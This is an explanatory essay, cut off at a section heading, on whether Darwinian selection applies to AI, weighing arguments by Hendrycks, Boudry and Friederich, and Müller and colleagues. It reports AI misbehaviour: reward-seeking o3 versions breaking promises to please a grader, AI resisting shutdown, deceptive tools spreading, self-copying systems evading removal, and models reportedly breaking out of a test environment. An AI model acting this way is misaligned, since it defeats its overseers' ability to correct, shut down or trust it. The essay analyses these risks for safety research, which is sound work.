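| Sharing drove the leap (Henrich, Hanson) | Small differences between individual minds mattered less than a growing pool of shared knowledge | No single system can learn or discover enough alone, and innovations spread to others |
| Better brains drove the leap (Yudkowsky) | Sharing could take off only after brains had changed | A system can keep improving its own thinking faster than others can copy it |
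| Selection changed direction (Christiano) | Evolution had left easy improvements unmade | Developers are already looking for such improvements and overlook few of them |

Experiments on AI can help test assumptions that human history can't settle, because researchers can vary the model and the network separately. They could give a weak model and a strong one the same research problems, alone and in groups, with the same total computing budget so that groups don't do better simply by having more attempts. If the strong model working alone matched a group of its own copies, that would count against the prediction that AI's leap must come from networks. If groups did much better, that would support the prediction, at least for that kind of problem.

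## Checking whether natural selection acts on AI systems

Some writers go beyond comparing AI with human evolution and claim that AI systems are evolving, so the ones that spread best will take over regardless of what their developers intended. The idea dates back to 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

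Natural selection is change in a population because some inherited variants spread faster than others. Nothing in that definition requires DNA, so selection could act on software. But people also talk about AI's "evolution" when they mean only that AI keeps changing, and it can change a great deal without any selection. Before accepting an evolutionary argument about AI, ask:

1. What is the unit of selection, the thing whose variants compete and leave copies?
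2. Do the units vary, pass on their differences and spread at different rates because of them?
3. Who controls the copying?
4. Which trait does selection favor?

### The unit and the three conditions

"AI is evolving to keep its customers" could be a claim about models, the companies that sell them, or the combinations of software and staff that banks put together. Suppose two suppliers build payment-screening tools on the same model, and one goes bankrupt. Selection may have acted on the suppliers or their tools, but not on the model, because both suppliers used it.

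The units also have to belong to one population, which *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* defines as units that affect one another's fitness. Two screening tools do this when they compete for a bank's contract, but a screening tool and a chess program don't. An increase in chess programs is therefore no sign that they are outcompeting screening tools.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in 1970. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, treat them as a minimal definition:

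- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Differential fitness: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
- Heredity: parents that do well tend to have offspring that do well.

If every bank uses the same tool, there is no variation. If the tools differ but banks drop them for reasons unrelated to those differences, such as mergers, no variant has higher fitness. If suppliers design each year's tools from scratch, without regard to what sold last year, there is no heredity.

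A population can also change because all its members change. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* uses Lewontin's contrast between "transformational" change, in which individuals alter, and "variational" change, in which some variants become more common. Suppose a supplier sends every bank an overnight update that makes its tool harder to remove. The banks become more dependent on the tool, but the change is transformational because no variant has outcompeted another. The supplier's decision caused it, so a remedy would have to address that decision.

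### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population's average:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a unit has, and w is its fitness, the number of units it contributes to the next round. The average fitness is w̄, and Δz is the difference between a unit's trait and the average trait of its successors.

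Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if units with more of the trait tend to spread faster, negative if they tend to spread more slowly, and zero if neither is true. Dividing it by average fitness gives the change due to selection. E(wΔz) is the average change in the trait from units to their successors, weighted by fitness because changes in units with more successors affect more of the next round. Biologists call this change transmission, and it includes mutation, learning and, for AI, redesign.

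Suppose banks use 100 equally capable AI tools. Half are deeply embedded in the banks' procedures (z = 1) and half are easy to remove (z = 0). For every 100 embedded tools in use this year, banks keep 95 and install 25 more of the same kind, so the renewal rate is 1.2. For every 100 removable tools, they keep 70 and install 10 more, so the rate is 0.8. These rates can serve as fitness because *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* defines an individual's fitness as births minus deaths plus one, which counts survival as well as reproduction. For an embedded tool, this is 0.25 − 0.05 + 1 = 1.2.

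Average fitness is 1. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages:

(½ × 1.2 × 1 + ½ × 0.8 × 0) − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1

If each tool's successors are just like it, the second term is zero, and the embedded share rises from 50% to 60%. Average capability doesn't change, because every tool has the same capability and its covariance with fitness is therefore zero. So natural selection can increase integration without increasing capability. It could even lower average capability. If embedded tools scored 70 on a test and removable ones 80, the same selection would lower the average from 75 to 74.

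If developers make 20% of the embedded tools removable in each round, the average Δz for embedded tools is −0.2, and the second term is ½ × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.12. The total change in the first round is 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02, so the embedded share falls to 48%. Making one in six embedded tools removable would have exactly canceled the effect of selection in that round.

| Round | Embedded share, selection only | Embedded share, with redesign |
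|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 69% | 46% |
| 3 | 77% | 45% |
| Long run | 100% | 40% |

The redesign has to continue, because embedded tools still have the higher renewal rate. If developers stopped, the share would start to climb again.

*Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation is a mathematical identity, which follows from the definitions of its terms, rather than a prediction. It therefore can't show that any of this is happening, and someone still has to measure the renewal rates. Even a positive covariance wouldn't prove that embedding causes renewals, because well-run banks might both embed their tools more deeply and renew more contracts. According to *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics*, the equation applies to any mode of transmission, including learning and culture, so applying it to AI doesn't imply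 that AI resembles an animal species.

### How quickly selection works

In the example, each round of selection multiplies the ratio of embedded to removable tools by 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. If 1% of tools were embedded at first, they would become the majority after 12 rounds. If one in a million were embedded at first, it would take 35 rounds. With annual contracts, that is 35 years, and suppliers would probably have replaced every tool several times by then.

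In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) prove more generally that when selection can only spread a behavior that already exists, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior starts out rare. They compare this "Darwinian" process with two others. In "Lamarckian" evolution, individuals also pass on what they learn. In "agent-directed" evolution, each individual generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

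AI can change quickly because developers can keep what a model learns. In the Price equation, however, changes from learning and redesign fall under transmission rather than selection. An argument that natural selection will make AI change quickly may therefore predict the speed correctly but misidentify the cause.

Large redesigns also weaken the link between selection and improvement. If z is fitness itself, the first term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average, which can't be negative. Average fitness therefore never falls when successors are exact copies. In the bank example, it rises from 1 to 1.04 with selection alone but falls to 0.992 when developers make embedded tools removable. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, which may differ greatly from them. Without further assumptions,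 average fitness in this model may not increase and can shrink toward zero. It reaches the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a successor that stays like itself.

### More and less Darwinian processes

A process can meet Lewontin's conditions and still have little in common with the evolution of wild animals. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. One is how faithfully offspring copy their parents. Another is whether small changes in a design usually cause small changes in fitness, which lets a population improve step by step. A third is whether individuals succeed because of their own features or through luck.

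The cells in a human body are an in-between case. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* describes an argument that they meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, since they vary, pass on their features and multiply at different rates, but are not "paradigmatic" Darwinian populations. Boudry and Friederich also class most computer viruses as marginal cases, because the viruses copy themselves without any source of variation.

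Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from the standard biological case in several ways. Animals mostly inherit traits from their parents, while AI companies also borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. Developers may also make large, planned changes from one system to the next. Above all, people with some foresight choose which systems to keep.

This affects how much a reader can take from biology. Lewontin's conditions support the conclusion that variants with higher fitness will become more common, as the embedded tools did. They don't support the expectation that AI will acquire the typical traits of wild animals, which came from many generations of selection without a selector. (Whether competition would make AI selfish is a separate dispute.)

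### Breeders and ecosystems

To predict which traits will spread, it is most useful to know who controls the copying. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In breeder selection, people set the criteria and control which AI systems reproduce. In ecosystem selection, AI systems copy themselves and no one sets the criteria. Boudry and Friederich distinguish domestication from "going feral" in nearly the same way.

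Tierra, an early experiment in artificial life, is a case of ecosystem selection. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes how its programs copied themselves in a kind of digital soup for many generations and competed for memory and processing time. No one scored them. Such systems have produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and evolutionary arms races. They ran in sandboxes, isolated environments from which the programs couldn't spread. Programs therefore don't have to be loose on the internet to undergo ecosystem selection rather than breeding.

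The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is harder to classify. It started with one coding agent, built on an AI model that stayed the same throughout. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those that had scored well on coding tests and had few offspring. The parent analyzed its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The resulting agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code. Over about two weeks, performance on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

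All of Lewontin's conditions hold here. Agents differed, offspring inherited their parents' code, and high scorers tended to have more offspring. The favored trait was a capability, and it could spread without any institution using the agents. The capability was also fairly general. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the original agent solved 19%.

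An agent's immediate success was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. The best agent's ancestry included two dips in performance. A successor system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore considers how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Harris similarly concludes, on theoretical grounds, that long-run success depends on an AI's ability to design successors that do well rather than on its own fitness.

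Müller and colleagues think the Darwin Gödel Machine brings AI development closer to ecosystem selection. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, because people chose the tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. Boudry is right about the 2025 version, whose agents could rewrite their own code but not the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. That gives the AI more control over variation, but the selection is still breeding as long as people choose the tests and decide which programs run.

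Breeders don't always get the traits they want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In one market, agents paid a fine for each wrong answer. In another, they paid for every token they wrote but nothing for wrong answers. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a rewritten copy of a profitable agent's instructions. Nobody told the agents how the market worked.

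Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens. The second market didn't penalize accuracy, but agents that wrote more also tended to calculate better, so selection for brevity favored instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy fell. Anyone arguing about which trait selection favors therefore has to consider what else comes with that trait.

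Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version, in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone may have improved the instructions, so part of the rise in the first market may have come from transmission. The collapse in the second market is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy fell even though rewriting alone seemed to raise it. Real markets are more complicated, since customers can check answers and agents can trade with one another.

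Lo and Zhao show mathematically that if a breeder's evaluation rewards the wrong behavior, generating more variants only speeds up convergence on that behavior, while the measured scores keep improving. Domestication also does not guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could breed AI systems for lethality and still control every copy.

### Whether breeding can turn into an ecosystem

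Müller and colleagues worry mainly that breeders may lose control. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as the taste of their milk. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* presents their argument that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape. Boudry answers that decades of breeding stronger chess programs haven't made them harder to control. That shows capability needn't make a system try to escape. But chess is a weak test of what would happen with more general systems, because skill at chess doesn't help a program copy software, while skill at programming or hacking might.

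Once systems copy themselves, imperfect attempts to remove them would favor those that are hardest to remove. Suppose a cleanup deletes 99% of ordinary self-copying programs but only 90% of a rare variant that hides better. Each cleanup multiplies the ratio of variant to ordinary programs by ten. If the variant starts as one program in 10,000, it makes up about half of the survivors after four cleanups. Antibiotic resistance spreads in a similar way. Boudry accepts the mechanism but expects a long arms race that neither side finally wins, as with computer viruses.

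### AI development in 2026

Several kinds of selection are probably going on at once, with different units.

| Unit | How traits pass on | What helps it spread | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company's model | Developers reuse data, code and designs | Test results and sales | The company |
| A modified version of an open model | Users copy, retrain or merge models | Usefulness to whoever downloads it | Many separate users |
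| An agent in an automated search | AI rewrites the agent's code or instructions | Scores on chosen tests | The researchers |
| A tool installed at a bank | Suppliers and banks repeat setups that work | Renewals and new contracts | Suppliers and customers |

All four are forms of breeding, but control is loosest over open models, which anyone can download and alter. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval farmers breeding crops without a central plan, and adds that breeders with different tastes are less likely to converge on one dangerous type. This is a good reply to the claim that selection among open models is blind, but it doesn't help much with enforcement, because a single breeder can ignore a safety rule that all the others follow.

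In some apparent cases of AI evolution, selection acts on a different unit from the one people assume. Lo and Zhao open with OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents tried different approaches, shared intermediate findings and built on promising ones, reaching the proposed solution in about 88 hours. Lo and Zhao reasonably say this resembles evolution. But it was the approaches that spread, so the result is not evidence that selection favored some agents over others.

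AI systems have copied themselves autonomously in tests, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry*. They agree that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that the ability makes a transition to ecosystem selection possible. For that to happen, the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and keep finding computers to run on without anyone's permission. Müller and colleagues want regulation before there is proof that the transition is close, because the damage could be irreversible. Someone can accept this argument for precaution while doubting that AI systems are evolving freely now.

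### Whether a system can become a lineage

Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to enforce until regulators can measure how close a system is to evolving by itself. They propose checking the whole system, including its memory and tools as well as the model, for five properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how the check might work.

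| Property | What to look for | The Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Can it create new instances of itself autonomously? | Only within a procedure that people designed |
| Persistence | Do prompts, memories, tools or code carry over? | Yes, code does |
| Variation | Can it rewrite, retrain or merge itself? | Yes, it rewrites its code |
| Selection pressure | Do rewards, test scores, sales or survival favor some variants? | Yes, test scores do |
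| Access to its environment | Can it use browsers, cloud services, robots or an institution's workflows? | Very little, because it runs in a sandbox |

The machine has persistence, variation and selection pressure, which correspond roughly to Lewontin's conditions. Limits on its replication and on its access to the outside world keep it from becoming an independent lineage, so those limits are the ones to watch if someone adapts the design for commercial use.

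Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing where each version's prompts, memories and tools came from. They would also require shutdown tests before release and forbid systems from deploying themselves unsupervised or acquiring cloud computing on their own. They don't say how to weigh the five properties against one another, or how much of each is too much.

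The question of whether a system can become a lineage is meant for AI that might evolve without people. A bank's screening tool could easily be judged unable to, since it can't copy itself or rent a server. Yet in the worked example, the embedded share of such tools rose from 50% to 60% in a single round because banks and suppliers did the copying. To detect that kind of selection, a regulator would need to compare the renewal rates of embedded and removable tools at similar banks.

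## Judging the argument that competition produces selfish AI

Selection can spread AI tools that are hard to remove, even if they are no more capable than their rivals. A stronger claim is that competition will also make AI selfish, and that people may lose control of their future as a result. Samuel Butler's 1863 prediction about machines was a forerunner of this claim. According to Boudry and Friederich, many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution drives life toward ever greater perfection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, drops that assumption and starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

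### Hendrycks's argument step by step

Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Laid out in full, his argument runs:

1. Companies and states compete, so they hand more and more decisions to AI.
2. Many different AI systems will exist, and developers will copy or imitate the successful ones.
3. Selfish systems will spread faster than unselfish ones.
4. Those systems will become hard to remove.
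5. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Hendrycks illustrates delegation with an imagined company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. Its managers then find it more efficient to ask for a whole campaign. Companies like this may later give their AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. People check the work carefully at first, but stop after months or years without an error. Companies that refuse to delegate lose out to those that do. All of this is integration, which requires the AI to be cheap and good at its job but not to outperform the best people at everything.

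Selection also needs variety among AIs. Hendrycks describes an optimistic world with little of it, in which one well-meaning laboratory dominates the market and its researchers decide what nearly all advanced AI is like. He considers this world highly improbable, and the fall in ChatGPT's market share since 2025 supports his view.

Hendrycks calls behavior "selfish" if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals because lions that do so leave more offspring. Hendrycks expects an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" to do better than one told "don't break the law", because the first has more options. He thinks deception, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown will spread for similar reasons.

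This definition is broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts AI as selfish when it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. By this definition, a simple program that replaces a bank's clerks could be selfish. But its success wouldn't show that AI will lie to its users, so it matters which selfish trait the evidence is about.

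One objection is that people evolved too, and they often cooperate. Hendrycks answers that cooperation is beneficial when the parties are similar, roughly equal and dependent on one another, and that these conditions wouldn't hold between people and far more capable AI. So the argument depends on superhuman ability at this step, before the conclusion about losing control. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to cooperate with them.

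The step about removal doesn't depend on superhuman ability. Hendrycks argues that operators are much more likely to switch off an AI that is easy to remove than one that is tightly integrated into daily operations, so the integrated one survives. He adds that especially savvy systems will "enmesh themselves in essential functions" such as power grids and finance. Systems would need some skill to do that on purpose, but suppliers and customers can integrate them instead, as they did in the example of the embedded banking tools.

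Hendrycks's own account of web browsers suggests that the advantage of being hard to remove has limits. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites worked only with it. But as the browser became slow, unstable and incompatible with newer sites, people left it for rivals such as Chrome, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

The conclusion about humanity's future explicitly depends on AI becoming more intelligent than people. Hendrycks notes that the survival of tigers and gorillas depends on people, who are physically weaker but more intelligent. If AI never surpassed human intelligence, the earlier steps could still produce power grids that nobody dared to run without AI. That would be serious, but people could plan a replacement without a more intelligent opponent working against them. Someone who cites AI's place in the power grid as evidence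 that superior minds will rule us is inferring superhuman capability from integration without an argument to connect them.

### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think Hendrycks shifts between two senses of "natural selection". The broad sense includes breeding, which also meets those conditions, while the narrow sense covers only blind selection, in which no one chooses which animals reproduce. Hendrycks uses the broad sense to show that selection applies to AI, but then predicts selfishness, which biologists have good reason to expect from blind selection.

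Breeders have selected many dog breeds for obedience and low aggression, and they often kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people. But some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and selection produced those too. So we can't tell whether AI will be docile or aggressive just from knowing that it undergoes selection. We also need to know what the selectors want. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that seem deceitful or power-hungry.

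Hendrycks might answer that competition leaves developers little choice. His evidence is that AI has become less transparent as it has become more capable. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, but today's models learn abilities that their developers don't foresee. Boudry and Friederich agree that this is a problem for safety, but they don't think it makes selection blind. Farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and although their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous, they still chose which plants to keep.

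Competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer as engineering and regulation have improved. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988, security failures at Pan Am came to light, and legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become one of the safest sources of energy, although critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

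Whether competition has this effect depends on who pays for accidents. Suppose human checks on a bank's AI cost $1 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a disastrous failure from 2% to 1%. If a failure would cost the bank $50 million, the checks save it an average of only $500,000 a year, so a rival that drops them gains an advantage. If a failure would also cost the bank's customers $150 million, the checks save the bank and its customers a combined average of $2 million a year. A law that made the bank compensate its customers would make the checks worth keeping for the bank.

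Aviation is a hopeful precedent, but plane crashes are easy to notice and investigators can usually trace their causes. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it can fail in many more ways. They reply that its many uses will also bring many kinds of testing, all of which can select against dangerous behavior. However, tests can select only against behavior they reveal.

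Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that realizes what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They object that this explanation is close to circular, because the AI would have to be selfish already. Natural selection could explain the selfishness only if that trait built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They don't rule out other routes to deceptive AI, but those routes wouldn't support an argument from evolution.

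Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about feral systems. They would expect AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for many generations to seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. They can't rule out that someone will release such systems, by accident or on purpose. But they also think a very intelligent AI that escaped might plan its own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

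Boudry and Friederich answer the claim that competition will breed an instinct for domination well, but their reply works less well against the claim that AI will become hard to remove. A supplier earns more from customers who can't leave, so it may deliberately develop AI that customers come to depend on. Even if the AI obeys its supplier completely, a bank that uses it could be left with no fallback. This part of Hendrycks's argument therefore still stands, although AI would become hard to remove because of suppliers' commercial interests rather than an AI's wish to survive.

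### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry renewed the warning in the journal PNAS. They call AI that can undergo Darwinian evolution "evolvable AI" and suggest it could begin a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

They think evolvable AI could be dangerous well before it matched human intelligence. Their example, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, is the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI systems also use resources that people need, so efficient self-copying systems would sooner or later divert some of those resources. *Robot Evolution* had similarly argued that physical robots with the intelligence of an animal might do serious harm, especially if they cooperated like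 ants or wasps.

In a passage quoted by Boudry, Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI for cognitive ability will erode control by "closing the very gap that enables human control". This claim depends on AI becoming more capable, whereas the comparison with rabies depends on AI copying itself freely. Both could be true, but they need separate evidence, because we can't infer from better test scores that a simple program could spread like a virus, or from the behavior of a virus whether cleverer systems will disobey.

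Boudry again answers that selection by many breeders is still breeding, and that chess programs haven't resisted control as they have become stronger. Müller and colleagues had anticipated part of this answer. They write that even if a company selects for docility, platforms may then select for engagement and criminals for offensive ability. Boudry replies that these are still human choices, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. That decision explains the harm without assuming that cigarettes are selfish.

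The tobacco comparison is sensible, but it implies that breeding can produce products that people find hard to give up. For someone worried about dependence on AI, it doesn't matter much whether biologists would call the process blind. It does affect the remedy, because consumer protection and liability can change what a company sells but would do nothing to a program that copies itself without an owner.

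Boudry also thinks that selection currently works against deception, because AI companies retrain models that deceive. Whether it does depends on how often people notice the deception. Suppose tools that exaggerate their results gain 20% more customers a year than honest rivals if nobody finds out, but lose their customers when they are caught. These tools will spread faster than honest ones as long as customers catch fewer than one in six of them each year.

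In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures difficult to find. If a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Once institutions give the system a million tasks a day, they should expect about ten failures daily. Wider integration makes the failures frequent even though the system's capability hasn't changed.

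Müller and colleagues add that the most useful systems may be harder to control and that deception could give AI leverage over people. They base their call for early regulation on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious harm.

Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore agree about the most dangerous case but disagree mainly about how close it is and whether present AI has anything like an interest of its own.

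Boudry holds that deception in the biological sense requires such an interest. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving anything, but the genes behind the markings spread if the deception works. He argues that a deployed language model has no comparable interest, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but during training, behavior that earns a high score becomes more common.

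### How training can select unwanted behavior

Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which is called reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

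*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what models believed. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

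| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to test whether the later version was simply more easily influenced by documents. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly chose the style the grader preferred as training went on. When the documents instead described conflicts between the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the models' behavior changed comparatively little. This suggests that training had made them more sensitive to graders in particular. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, though, and the results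 may not apply outside coding.

The experiments don't show that o3 wants to survive or spread. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that uses approval to protect another goal. Selection in these experiments also makes a way of behaving more common within one model, rather than favoring one model over another as in Hendrycks's argument.

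Even so, the findings make domestication less reassuring. Dogs don't know what their breeders are looking for, but a reward-seeking model that works out what a safety test rewards may pass it while remaining ready to behave differently elsewhere. The model doesn't have to be selfish already for this to happen, so it avoids Boudry and Friederich's objection that stories about hidden motives assume selfishness from the start. The process still counts as breeding, because people chose the graders and ran the training, but it may have produced a model other than the one they wanted.

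*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore when reinforcement learning would favor reward-seeking. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a habit useful in only one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and that each round of successful training multiplies the frequency of a strategy by 1.1. If all 100 rounds use the same kind of task, both strategies benefit equally and the habit keeps its lead. If the rounds are split evenly among 20 kinds of task, each with its own habit, each habit benefits from only five rounds, while reward-seeking benefits from all 100 and ends up nearly nine times as common as any one habit. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking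 works equally well in every task and that what a model learns about it in one task carries over to the others.

A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that explicit reasoning about reward might also spread because it helps a model discover effective strategies faster, even if the reasoning is ineffective at first. Developers vary their training partly to make models more general, so greater capability and greater reward-seeking could arrive together. That would be a side effect of how people train AI and wouldn't show that intelligence itself produces selfishness.

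### Instrumental convergence

The theory of instrumental convergence also predicts self-preservation and power-seeking, even without selection. According to the theory, both are useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner will tend to pursue them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

Suppose an AI agent expects to finish its job 90% of the time if its operators can switch it off, and 98% of the time if it disables the switch first. It will disable the switch if its only goal is to finish, but not if obeying a shutdown order is part of the job. The agent doesn't need rivals, copies or customers to behave this way, but it does need to understand that people can switch it off, have some way of preventing this, and have a goal that gives it no reason to leave the switch alone.

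Hendrycks uses this reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, alongside natural selection. He expects many AI systems to develop self-preservation because they can achieve their goals only if they continue to function. He also expects selection to favor systems that are hard to switch off, because they outlast the others. Resistance to shutdown that comes from selection should build up as systems compete over many rounds of copying, whereas planning could produce it in the first system that plans well enough.

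In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry prefers the evolutionary argument to instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. Elsewhere, he distinguishes the lasting drives of animals from the narrow goals that people program into computers. He says a language model just sits there when nobody is using it.

This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence brings ambition, but the coffee argument doesn't depend on a lasting drive. An agent that wants only to finish today's task could still have a reason to prevent a shutdown today. A reader commenting on Boudry's article points to an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Boudry and Friederich's distinction between bred and feral systems wouldn't predict that, because the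 models hadn't evolved in the wild. Resourceful pursuit of a task is a more likely explanation, though we can't tell from the break-out alone why the models did it.

### What each argument assumes

Only some conclusions about AI depend on it copying itself. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers can't evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate without human help. That condition is reasonable for an independent species of machine. But AI can become indispensable while people do all the copying, and instrumental convergence doesn't require any copying.

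| Argument | Capability | Integration | Copying | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish systems become hard to remove (Hendrycks) | Good enough for people to rely on | High | People or AI copy successful systems | Better-designed goals, checks inside AI systems, and regulation |
| Humanity loses control (Hendrycks) | Greater than human | High, as people delegate decisions | As above, and increasingly by AI | The same measures, before AI surpasses people |
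| Breeding can keep AI docile (Boudry and Friederich) | Any level, if people stay in control | Compatible with wide use | People control it | Keep that control, and use regulation and liability to reward safety |
| Evolvable AI escapes control (Müller and colleagues) | Can be below human, but greater ability makes control harder | Not required | AI copies itself, with inherited differences | Complete, centralized control of copying |
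| Training produces reward-seeking (Højmark and colleagues) | Enough to form beliefs about the grader | Not required | Not required | Measure it throughout training and look for ways to reduce it |
| Planning produces self-preservation (instrumental convergence) | Good planning and awareness of shutdown | Not required | Not required | Build systems that accept shutdown |

These remedies can conflict. Centralized control of copying might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but if only a few companies could then supply AI, a bank would have fewer alternatives when its supplier failed. Open models give the bank another option, but once people have downloaded a model, nobody can reliably recall every copy.

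## Judging the argument that people lose influence as institutions adopt AI

Selection can also act on the organizations that use AI. If companies that hand decisions to AI grow faster than companies that don't, AI will make a growing share of the economy's decisions, even if every system obeys its owner. States that rely on AI could likewise outcompete other states, and ideas that AI spreads easily could crowd out other ideas. Some writers fear that people would gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and their own culture. Hendrycks worries about the same pressure to delegate, but this argument doesn't depend on AI becoming selfish.

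### Bad measures and automated companies

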